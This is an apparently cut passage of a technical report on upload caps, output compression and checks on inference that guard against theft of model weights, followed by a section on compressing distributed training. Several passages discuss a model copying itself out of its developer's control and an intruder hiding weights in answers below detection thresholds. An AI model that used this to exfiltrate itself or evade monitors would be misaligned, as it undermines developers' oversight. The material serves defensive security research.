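The example is out of date. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 TB, so the same books would be more than six times its size. Output has also grown very fast. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 was producing about 2 trillion tokens every six months. By October 2025, OpenAI's API was processing roughly 8.6 trillion tokens a day across all its models. If a tenth of those were output, the API would have produced 2 trillion output tokens in under three days. An upload cap can therefore delay the theft of a popular model's weights, but it probably can't keep the model's lifetime uploads below the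 size of the weights.

Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in security, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply ensure that nobody extracts the weights without defeating the site's physical security, for instance by walking out with a drive. The post also gives about a 60% chance that serious work on limiting and compressing uploads would be a useful line of defence even if it couldn't ensure this. The growth in output is mainly a reason to lower the 25% estimate.

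The big advantage of a cap over most security measures is that counting bytes is much easier than recognising an attack. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre so that several independent monitors can count the bytes, and building some monitors from unusual hardware in case the standard parts contain a backdoor. Developers could also choose a cable too slow to carry the weights quickly, which would help even if all the monitors failed. They can also reduce how much data needs to leave. Prompts don't need to be sent back, because customers already have them. Rejected drafts and most of the model's reasoning can stay inside, and researchers who use the model heavily can work at an adjoining site with its own cap.

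### What Anthropic does

Anthropic introduced upload limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's more than 100 other new controls. Anthropic expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The limits had already been useful in another way, because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems.

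Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the limits more modestly, as making the removal of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the harm that Claude Opus 4.6 might do on its own initiative. One danger it considers is a model copying itself out of the company's control, which a cap on outgoing data slows as much as it slows a human thief.

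Anthropic still listed upload limits among its ten controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second risk report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the upload limit has a known weakness. The protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop either.

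### The worst-case time

Anthropic's public descriptions give no figure for the cap, but a simple formula shows what a cap could achieve. Let S be the size of the weights, c the compression ratio an intruder achieves on them, and D the daily output to users. Let r be the fraction of its original size to which the developer can shrink that output. The cap has to let through at least D × r per day, and the intruder has to send S ÷ c. If the intruder takes the whole channel, this takes

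T = S ÷ (c × D × r)

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use an example in which the model and the daily traffic are both about 1 TB. With those values, the formula gives:

| Output shrunk to | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full size (r = 1) | 1 day | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| one tenth (r = 0.1) | 10 days | 2.5 days | 15 hours |

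Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which is now routine, gives a compression ratio of 4. Research published in January 2026 found that models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters could be compressed about 16-fold with little loss, though its 100-fold figure is less well supported. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so 16 is better used as a cautious planning figure than as an established result.

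If the 1 TB file already holds 4-bit weights, it can probably shrink by only another third to a half. T would then be five to seven days if output is reduced to a tenth of its size.

A cap set at the daily average would delay customers' answers at busy hours. If the cap has to allow twice the average, every time in the table halves. The times in the table are for an intruder who controls every site that serves the model. If ten sites share the traffic equally and the intruder controls only one, that site's cap is a tenth of the total and the theft takes ten times as long.

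Growth in traffic can shorten T as much as compression does. Google processed about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and around 1,000 trillion in July. If output doubles and the cap rises with it, T halves, just as it does when an intruder uses half as many bits per weight. Weights get harder to compress with each step, but nothing similar limits the growth of output.

### Compressing the output

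Developers can offset some of this by compressing what they send to users. Greenblatt proposed placing a weaker model, which the developer can accept losing, at both ends of the capped connection. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and a method called arithmetic coding sends only the information that the prediction lacked. A token to which the weaker model gave probability p takes about −log2 p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 6.6 bits at 1%. A token sent without prediction takes about 17 bits.

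In an early test for Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger trained small models to imitate larger ones and used them to compress the larger models' output to less than 1 bit per token. The larger models always chose their most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict than the varied answers chatbots usually give. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

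Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and two more drastic ones in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic. The last column of the table applies the formula above, with S and D at 1 TB and the weights compressed fourfold.

| Method | Output shrunk to | Text unchanged? | Tested on | T at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding, general model | 0.18 | yes | real chatbot conversations | 1.4 days |
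| Arithmetic coding, model tuned by topic | about 0.09 | yes | real chatbot conversations | 2.8 days |
| Short rewrite, then arithmetic coding | about 0.03 | no | mathematics and code | about 8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006–0.004 | no | mathematics, science and code | 2 to 14 months, if it always worked |

For comparison, the common compression program gzip shrinks most text to about 0.33 of its size.

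The tuning in the second row uses LoRA adapters, small add-ons that fit a model to one kind of text. Choosing the adapter from the user's prompt alone works nearly as well as choosing it after seeing the answer. Both sides already have the prompt, so identifying the adapter doesn't have to use any of the upload limit.

Lossless coding is the safest of these methods because users get exactly the same text, and it roughly offsets compression of the weights. If neither the output nor the weights are compressed, T is one day. If the output is compressed to 0.09 of its original size and the weights are compressed fourfold, T is almost three days. If the weights are compressed 16-fold instead, T falls to about 17 hours.

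However, the weaker model has to produce exactly the same probabilities on both sides, or the text comes out garbled. Rinberg and colleagues note in their paper on verification that repeated runs of the same model often differ slightly, even with the same random seed. The developer also has to pay to run the weaker model twice for every answer.

The strong model can save more, with little extra computation, by rewriting its own answer before arithmetic coding compresses it. The rewritten answer is shorter but keeps enough information for a reader to infer the correct solution. This does about twice as well as generating several answers and keeping the most compressible one. The tests used mathematics and coding problems whose answers researchers could check. It is less clear that the method suits a customer who has ordered a long report or a large program, because that customer needs the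 details.

### Ten bits per answer

The yes-or-no method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the cap, attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its attempt, such as whether a step is correct. The stronger Claude Opus answers yes or no, and Haiku revises its solution. Opus can work out Haiku's questions by running an identical copy of Haiku inside the cap, so only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave. By comparison, a full Opus answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits.

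Rinberg and colleagues counted how often this rescued problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve. The share was 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions, which requires no help from Opus at all:

| Test | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19% | 23% |
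| MATH (geometry) | 28% | 37% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 36% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7% | 8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11% | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from letting Haiku try the problems again. The ten bits from Opus added nine percentage points at best, and results on AIME were worse with them. The 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems, and Haiku solved 67% of those on its second try without help. A small model can't write questions about gaps it can't identify. When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, the share of failed problems that Haiku then solved rose to 52% on short programs and 13% on the expert questions, so better questions might make the method more useful.

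A service would have to detect the failures and send those answers by another method, and they would then make up most of its traffic. Suppose the ten bits are enough for 30% of answers, at a ratio of 0.001, and the other 70% fall back to lossless coding at 0.1. The average ratio is then 0.07. With uncompressed weights, T rises from 10 days under lossless coding alone to 14, compared with 1,000 days if the method always worked. Whoever sets an upload limit can count on lossless coding today, and perhaps on rewriting for some customers, but not yet on the ratios of 0.004 and below.

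### Intruders who take less

An intruder who used the whole channel would cut off every customer, and the developer would probably notice within minutes. Using a smaller share would be harder to notice but slower. If output were compressed to a tenth of its size and the weights to a quarter of theirs, stealing the weights would take 2.5 days with the whole channel and 25 days with a tenth of it.

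Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft in their verification paper. Fast theft finishes before anyone can react, intermediate theft takes days or weeks, and slow theft takes so many months that the stolen model may be out of date by the time it finishes. An upload limit rules out fast theft. To rule out intermediate theft, the developer also has to stop an intruder from hiding weights inside normal-looking answers.

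The paper proposes checking the model's answers. A language model uses random numbers generated from a seed to pick each token. A separate, trusted server can rerun the model with the same seed and check whether it gets the same tokens. Small differences are normal, so the researchers measured their usual size and flagged answers that exceeded it. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel. In the example with a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily traffic, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one.

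Compression also reduces this margin, shortening the 200 days to 50 at a ratio of 4 and to about 12 at a ratio of 16. The tests covered only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

Checking answers and compressing them protect against different intruders. Lossless compression preserves an answer's exact wording, including anything hidden in it, so it does little against an intruder who stays within normal traffic. Checking raises an alarm but does not slow down an intruder who ignores alarms and takes everything at once. To protect against both, a developer needs a tight upload cap and a reliable check.

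*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the check by letting the developer look at the evidence after every answer without the risk of a false alarm growing with each look. In tests on four models, it quickly caught every intruder who didn't know the seed. Within the test's 250 answers, it missed some who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that writes a trillion tokens a day would leak 1 TB in about nine months, and the check would gather evidence throughout.

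### Whether anyone notices in time

The extra days help only if the developer uses them to find the intruder. One incident in the blogger's account suggests that detecting a breach can take much longer than containing it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave access to several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. The model was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem 90 minutes after learning of it.

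Nobody accessed any weights in that case, and an alert on outgoing volume should come much sooner than the discovery of a misused key. But alerts can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology blocked nothing in its feedback contractors' traffic, and the setting that caused this also switched off the logs that would have revealed it. This is a good reason to prefer a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights over a limit set in software, because the cable works even if nobody reads a log.

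### What a cap does not protect

Upload limits protect only large files. Source code, passwords, training methods and many small models are small enough to leave under any practical cap. Some organisations run a public model with a private adapter of 10 to 200 MB. At a site that sends out 0.7 GB a day, a 200 MB adapter could leave in about seven hours.

An intruder may not need to remove the weights. Greenblatt points out that someone in control of the servers could use the model where it is, with no monitoring or safeguards. This is less harmful than losing the weights, because the developer can end it by regaining control of the servers, but the intruder could do considerable damage first.

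A rival can also train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The rival doesn't get the original weights, and the copy may be weaker, but no break-in is needed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets a minimum of roughly 10,000 transcripts in its definition of a successful distillation attack. At 20,000 tokens each, these would take up about 800 MB as plain text, less than a thousandth of a day's output in the example above. They are also ordinary answers to ordinary customers, so any cap high enough for the service to run would let them through.

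Anthropic defends against distillation by changing what customers see. It summarises the model's reasoning and uses a small model to paraphrase much of the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between its actions. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill in coding and cyberattacks, while the results for biology were mixed. The company describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as distillation gets harder.

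## How training updates are compressed

A developer can cut the traffic between replicas by using fewer bits for each entry of the gradient, by sending fewer entries, or by exchanging updates less often. The savings multiply:

bits per parameter per step = share of entries sent × bits per entry sent ÷ steps per exchange

Ordinary training with 16-bit gradients comes to 16 bits. Methods from 2025 and 2026 come to less than 0.01.

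### Fewer bits per entry

Gradients can be rounded more coarsely than weights because each gradient is one of thousands of small corrections, and later ones can make up for its errors. A finished model uses the same rounded weights, with the same errors, for every token.

Rounding at random helps the errors cancel. Suppose the format offers only 0 and 1, and an entry is 0.3. The software sends 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Each message is off by at least 0.3, but the average of 1,000 such messages will usually be within 0.03 of the true value.

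In 2014, speech-recognition researchers developed 1-bit SGD, which sends little more than the sign of each gradient entry, a 32-fold saving on 32-bit gradients. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is training on random samples of the data.) The rounding isn't random, so its errors would build up, and the researchers introduced error feedback to correct them.

Language-model developers have since tested 4 and 2 bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, used a 4-bit format with one sign bit and three exponent bits, so every value is a power of two. They found no loss of quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. Each replica converts the messages it receives to 32 bits before adding them, because adding in 4 bits would require rounding again.

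Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) reduced each entry to 2 bits in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Their software divides the range of values into four bins of equal width, then sends the bin number for each entry and a short table of each bin's average value. The bins are so wide that nearly all values fall in the middle two. For most entries, the two bits therefore show the value's sign and that it isn't extreme.

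Sarfi and colleagues sent only a few percent of the entries in each training update. Their 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70 whether those entries were sent as 2-bit, 3-bit or 32-bit values. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.1 means about 10% more perplexity. With 1-bit values the loss was 4.79, which made the model useless. A 2014 method worked with 1-bit values, but it sent every entry.

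### Fewer entries

Most entries of a gradient are close to zero. Top-k sparsification sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, and the receiver treats the rest as zero.

The choice of which entries to send matters a lot. When Sarfi and colleagues sent the largest 3.12% of entries, the loss was 2.70, compared with 2.98 when they sent a random 3.12%.

Each gradient entry sent needs a position as well as a value, and the position often takes more space. According to Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios*, typical software sends a 16-bit value with a 32-bit position. Sending 1% of the entries then takes 0.48 bits per parameter, so including the positions reduces the saving over a full 16-bit gradient from 100-fold to about 33-fold.

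### Error feedback

With error feedback, each replica keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to its next update. Suppose a model has three parameters and a replica may send one entry per round:

| Round | New correction | With leftovers added | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.8, −0.2 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.2 |

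The replica doesn't send the second parameter's correction in round 1. In round 2, it adds the leftover to that parameter's new correction, which makes the total larger than the first parameter's, so the replica sends it. Without error feedback, the replica would send 0.5 for the first parameter in round 2, and it would send nothing for the second parameter as long as that parameter's correction was the smaller one.

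Dropping entries can stop training. For example, two replicas with different data might compute the corrections (5, 2) and (−5, 2). If each sends only its largest entry, the messages are 5 and −5, which average to zero. The model doesn't change, so the replicas compute the same corrections in every later round. With error feedback, the unsent 2 grows to 4 and then to 6. In the third round, both replicas send 6 for the second parameter, and the model changes.

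With error feedback, small image-recognition networks can train on updates that leave out nearly all their entries, without much harm to accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Bounds and Nearly Optimal Algorithms in Distributed Learning with Communication Compression*, trained a network with 11 million parameters to 93.99% accuracy without compression, 94.35% when each chip sent 5% of the entries, and 93.99% when each sent 1%. A network with 270,000 parameters fell from 91.62% without compression to 91.27% at 5% and 89.68% at 1%. The results depend on the variant of error feedback, however. With EF21-SGD, whose proof of convergence needs milder assumptions than most, the smaller network reached only 66% at 5% and 56% at 1%.

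### Low-rank summaries

The gradient of a layer is a table of numbers, and some tables can be rebuilt from fewer numbers than they contain. A three-by-three multiplication table has nine entries, for example, but the row 1, 2, 3 and the column 1, 2, 3 are enough to rebuild it. Such a table has rank 1. PowerSGD, a method from 2019, approximates each gradient table as the sum of r rank-1 tables and sends only the row and column that define each one.

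For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the full gradient has about 67 million entries. At rank 4, PowerSGD sends 4 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 65,536 numbers, or 1,024 times fewer. It doesn't send positions, and machines along the way can add up the replicas' rows and columns, which they can't easily do with top-k messages. Error feedback adds whatever the approximation misses to the next gradient.

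The drawback is the computing needed to find the rows and columns. Han and colleagues trained BERT-large, a language model with 345 million parameters, at 3.32 steps per second with ordinary 16-bit gradients. With PowerSGD, training ran at 5.49 steps per second at rank 1 but only 3.03 at rank 64, slower than without compression. Making the columns perpendicular to each other took 40% of the training time.

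### Fewer exchanges

Local SGD sends messages less often without making them smaller. Each replica trains independently for H steps, and then all replicas average their weights, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. But the replicas' weights diverge between exchanges, and their average can perform worse than any single replica.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (2023), made this work for language models. All replicas start a round with the same weights. Each one takes H steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for every parameter. The replica then computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change over those steps, and the replicas apply the average with momentum:

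change = weights at the start of the round − replica's weights after H steps

momentum = β × old momentum + average change

new weights = old weights − α × (average change + β × momentum)

Here α sets the size of the update and β, a number below 1, sets how quickly old changes fade. Momentum keeps the model moving in directions that recur across many rounds. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with eight replicas and 15 local steps, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76, and DiLoCo without momentum 2.87. Longer rounds raised DiLoCo's loss to 2.81 with 50 local steps and 2.87 with 100. With 100 steps and 32 replicas, it was 3.05.

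DiLoCo's exchanges are rare but as large as before, so a slow link sits idle for most of a round and then holds everyone up. Streaming DiLoCo, the version by Douillard and colleagues, makes three changes:

- The replicas exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule. If a fragment has three of a model's 108 layers, the peak load falls 36-fold, while the total stays the same.
- Training continues while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives some steps later, each replica blends it with its own newer weights.
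- The messages use the 4-bit format described above.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the link speed needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time. For models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, ordinary training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gbps. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbps at all three sizes. Larger models don't need much more bandwidth because computation grows faster than the amount of data sent. Doubling a layer's width quadruples the number of parameters to send but requires about eight times as much arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each byte. The simulation left out the links inside each site, and the real training runs used only two replicas.

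*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) found that letting each data exchange take an entire round raised Streaming DiLoCo's loss from 2.67 to 2.71.

### SparseLoCo and the 146-fold ratio

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed, combines rare exchanges with top-k and 2-bit rounding. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo failed in their tests, with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum kept pushing the model along the few large entries that got through. SparseLoCo therefore drops DiLoCo's momentum and relies on error feedback alone. In each round, every replica computes:

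total = β × leftovers + change

message = the k largest entries of the total, rounded to 2 bits

new leftovers = total − message

All replicas then apply the same update:

new weights = old weights − α × average message

The buffer of unsent changes replaces momentum, since it is also a decaying sum of past changes. With β = 0.95, an unsent change loses half its weight in about 14 rounds. SparseLoCo does better when it sends 3% of the entries than when it sends all of them, because sending everything leaves nothing in the buffer to act as momentum.

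*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known compression ratio, from using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. SparseLoCo splits the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest update entries from each. Each entry's position within its block takes 12 bits to encode, because 2^12 = 4,096.

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

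896 ÷ 4,096 = 0.22 bits per parameter

Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146. They don't state the original precision, but the ratio is consistent with 32 bits per parameter. Compared with the 16-bit gradients that many developers use, the ratio is 73. The replicas trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent an average of about 0.007 bits per parameter per step, 2,200 times less than sending a 16-bit gradient at every step.

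The positions account for six sevenths of the message, so coding them better could shrink it further. Their order doesn't matter, so an ideal code would need 7.36 bits for each position instead of 12. That would raise the compression ratio to 219, relative to sending uncompressed 32-bit values. Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this ideal took too much computation, but Sarfi and colleagues describe a code that comes within 10% of it with negligible overhead.

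For a trillion-parameter model, each message is 27 GB instead of 2 TB, and a 100 Mbps line would take 36 minutes to send it. Over a 10,000-step run, the uploads would take about eight days, compared with 50 years for ordinary training on the same line.

### What the compression costs in quality

Sarfi and colleagues trained many versions of the same 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The table shows how much quality the versions lost. It assumes 12-bit positions throughout and 8-bit entries for DiLoCo.

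| Method | Local steps | Entries sent | Bits per parameter per step | Loss | Added perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | all | 16 | 2.69 | – |
| DiLoCo | 15 | all | 0.53 | 2.76 | 7% |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 3.12% | 0.029 | 2.70 | 1% |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 1.56% | 0.015 | 2.74 | 5% |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 0.78% | 0.007 | 2.79 | 11% |
| SparseLoCo | 50 | 12.5% | 0.035 | 2.78 | 9% |
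| SparseLoCo | 50 | 1.56% | 0.004 | 2.89 | 22% |
| SparseLoCo | 100 | 1.56% | 0.002 | 3.02 | 39% |

A 550-fold reduction barely affects perplexity here, but a 3,700-fold one raises it by 22%. Sending updates less often also makes it harder to keep each one small, because more of the parameters change in ways that matter during a long round, so the replicas need to send more entries. For the same total traffic, small messages every 15 steps did better than larger ones every 50 or 100.

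The Covenant-72B settings, with 1.56% of entries and 30 local steps, fall between two rows of the table, so the penalty at this model size would probably be between 5% and 22%.

Compressed training performs worse with more replicas. When each replica took 50 local steps between exchanges and sent 1.56% of its update's entries, the loss rose from 2.89 with eight replicas to 3.00 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. This is evidence against splitting a run across very many small sites.

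Two other results are more encouraging for SparseLoCo. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with 16 replicas and 50 local steps, with the replicas sending 6.25% of the entries, reached 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model came within 0.002 of ordinary training. Both models are small, and several of the researchers work for Covenant AI, which uses the method.

Nobody has shown that traffic can't be cut further. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues cut DiLoCo's traffic up to 16-fold in a different way, by exchanging only the part of the momentum that varies quickly from entry to entry. But in the table above, SparseLoCo already sends 18 times less data than DiLoCo and reaches a lower loss.

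### Why the ratios overstate the gain

The 146-fold ratio covers only what a replica sends, and each replica also has to receive the others' messages. In ordinary training, machines pass partial sums around a ring. Each machine sends a little less than two full gradients and receives the same amount, however many machines take part. Top-k messages are harder to combine this way because each replica picks different entries, so SparseLoCo's replicas download all the messages separately.

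With 20 replicas, each one receives 19 × 0.22 = 4.2 bits per parameter in every exchange, compared with about 30 bits in a ring with 16-bit gradients. Compression therefore reduces incoming data only sevenfold per exchange, and this saving disappears at about 146 replicas. Taking 30 local steps between exchanges still reduces traffic 30-fold. For a trillion-parameter model on a 100 Mbps line, the eight days of uploads come with 160 days of downloads.

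A central server could add up the messages and send back one compressed total. Huang and colleagues proved that compressing in both directions need not slow training more than compressing in only one, though their method needs several rounds of messages per update.

Compression also reduces training time by less than it reduces the data sent. Han and colleagues measured how long training took to reach a given accuracy on four chips in two machines with a 100 Gbps link. They argue that many earlier papers measured only steps per second and used 32-bit gradients as the baseline, even though 16-bit gradients are faster and nearly always as good.

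No top-k setting reached a good accuracy sooner than plain 16-bit training. At 0.5 bits per parameter, top-k sent 32 times less data and ran 1.7 times as many steps per second on BERT-large, but each step improved the model less. A variant that picks whole blocks of neighbouring entries did beat 16-bit training, but at 8 bits per parameter it only halved the data sent. PowerSGD gave a modest benefit.

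Compression ratios are easy to misstate because they depend on the baseline. Han and colleagues report that PowerSGD uses up to 94 times fewer bits than 16-bit gradients, but their measured 0.339 bits per parameter gives a ratio of 47 against 16 bits and 94 against 32.

These results are a good reason to doubt that compression speeds up training in a well-connected data centre, but they are much weaker evidence about training over slow links. At 100 Gbps, little time is spent waiting for data, so compression can't save much. A control that slows the links makes compression more worthwhile. When Sarfi and colleagues limited the connection between replicas to about 300 Mbps, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss two hours sooner, and compression added only 0.03% to the computing.

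### Why activations need other methods

All of these methods assume that each site holds a full replica of the model. If a replica is too big for one site, the developer has to split its layers between sites and send activations over the slow link. Activations are much harder to compress than gradients.

Random rounding works for gradients because the replicas add them up, and the errors cancel in the sum. Errors in activations may not cancel, because later layers do more than add. Suppose an activation of 1 is rounded to 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that its average is still 1. If the next layer squares it, the results are 0 and 4, which average 2 instead of 1. Wang, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees* that randomly rounding activations therefore produces a biased gradient, even when the rounding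 is correct on average, and that the bias is hard to measure or correct.

The errors also build up from one machine to the next. Suppose developers split a model over eight machines, each of the seven transfers between them adds an error of 1%, and the layers pass on earlier errors at the same relative size. The last machine works with an error of about 2.6% if the errors are independent, and 7% if they all point in the same direction. Layers that amplify errors would increase this error. The corrections sent back through the model pick up new errors at the same seven transfers.

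Error feedback can't repair this in the usual way, because the error left over from compressing one sentence's activations is of no use for the next sentence, which has different activations.

For training that goes over the same text several times, Wang and colleagues reduced the rounding errors from compressing activations. Both machines store the activations they last exchanged for each example, and the sender transmits only the change since then. As training settles, the changes shrink and so do the rounding errors. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters kept their quality with 2 to 4 bits for activations and 4 to 8 bits for the gradients sent back. On slow networks, training ran up to 4.3 times faster.

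The method has to send each example's activations uncompressed on the first pass, because it has no earlier ones to compare them with. If later passes use 4 bits, a 16-bit activation averages 5.2 bits over ten passes, but it stays at 16 bits if there is only one. The method therefore suits fine-tuning much better than pretraining, where developers train on most of the text only once or a few times. It also needed about 1 TB of storage for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

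Local steps don't reduce the activations sent between sites that share a replica either, because every token's activations have to cross the link in every step. If two sites shared a replica of Kimi K3 and it processed 400,000 tokens per step, 5.7 GB of activations would cross in each direction per step. An uncompressed gradient for that model takes 5.6 TB, so the activations would hardly matter in ordinary training. But SparseLoCo would reduce a replica's uploads to an average of 2.6 GB per step, less than half the size of the activations. So developers who train over slow links have a strong reason to keep each replica within one well-connected site, and for the largest models that site needs a lot of memory. DiLoCo's extra copy of the weights and its momentum raise the memory needed for weights and optimizer records by two thirds, though Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data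 in ordinary computer memory instead of on the chips.

### The least communication that training needs

A theorem ruling out further compression would make a bandwidth control much safer. Mathematicians have proved minimum amounts of communication for related problems since the 1980s, but these minimums are too low to help.

Tsitsiklis and Luo (1987), in *Communication Complexity of Convex Optimization*, studied two computers that each know one function of n variables. The functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, so their sum has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck. The computers exchange bits until one of them finds a point where the sum is within ε of its minimum. The proof counts possible answers. To find three variables to one part in a thousand, a computer has to pick out one of a billion points, and that takes about 30 bits. In general, the minimum grows as

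n × log(1/ε)

That is a fixed number of bits per variable for the whole computation, however many steps it takes.

Some restricted methods must send far more bits. Tsitsiklis and Luo showed that if the computers must send every gradient entry to the same precision, starting with the leading digits, the minimum grows with n², where n is the number of parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) proves an n² minimum for a related setting, in which the computer learns about the function one bit at a time. For a trillion parameters, n² is 10^24 bits. An ordinary run of 10,000 steps with 16-bit gradients sends about 10^17 bits per replica, millions of times fewer, so real training isn't one of these worst cases.

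In *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, Alistarh and Korhonen (2020) extended the result to N machines. The total communication required grows roughly as N × n × log(n/(Nε)), which is about as much as sending the finished solution to every machine. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of local computing, even if only one machine needs the answer. In the worst case, a method that sends fewer bits per round needs more rounds to compensate.

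The number of exchanges has a minimum too. Arjevani and Shamir showed in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization* (2015) that, for a broad class of methods, this minimum grows with the square root of δ, a measure of how much the machines' functions differ. If the functions are identical, the machines don't need to communicate, because any one of them can solve the problem alone. AI developers usually divide their data among machines at random, which makes the replicas' tasks very similar. This may partly explain why dozens of local steps do so little harm. However, Arjevani and Shamir state that their minimums don't apply to randomly divided data.

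Huang and colleagues come closest to real training, because their result covers functions that aren't bowl-shaped and gradients from random samples. They describe a compressor by δ, here the share of a gradient's squared length that it is sure to keep. Sending 64 of every 4,096 entries guarantees a δ of at least 1/64. After T steps with N machines, the remaining error in the worst case is at least of the order of

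σ ÷ √(N × T) + 1 ÷ (δ × T)

where σ measures the noise in the gradients. Compression appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster than the first as training goes on. It therefore makes the early phase longer, by a factor of up to 1/δ², and after that it costs very little. A long run gives the penalty more time to fade.

These minimums do little to make a bandwidth limit effective because they apply to the whole run, and large runs last for weeks. The proofs leave out constant factors, but Alistarh and Korhonen's comparison with sending the solution, here the model's weights, suggests a minimum of roughly 2 TB per machine for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Over 30 days, that averages about 6 Mbps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip node serving users sends about 11 Mbps of text, so a limit loose enough for inference would let the 2 TB through in 17 days.

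SparseLoCo still sends more data than the theoretical minimum, but it already achieves most of the possible reduction. In the 10,000-step example with 20 replicas, each replica sends about 9 TB and receives about 170 TB, whereas ordinary training would send 20,000 TB. The loss of quality shown at the bottom of SparseLoCo's table is what limits developers, though they may be able to recover some of that quality by training for longer.

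## What training over the ordinary internet has achieved

Small companies and volunteers have trained language models with up to 72 billion parameters over internet connections. The largest finished run, Covenant-72B, used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading 2025 model. The gap exists mainly because the organisers had too few chips and every participant needed enough memory for a whole copy of the model, while bandwidth explains little of it.

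A simple formula gives the computing in a run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to compute the corrections.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | Orion-100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 billion |
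| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Chips | up to 112 H100s | – | up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 48 A100s |
| Local steps between exchanges | 100 | 1 | 30 | about 10 |
| Share of time computing | 82% | – | 94.5% | 82% |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | – |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

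### From 10 billion parameters to 72 billion

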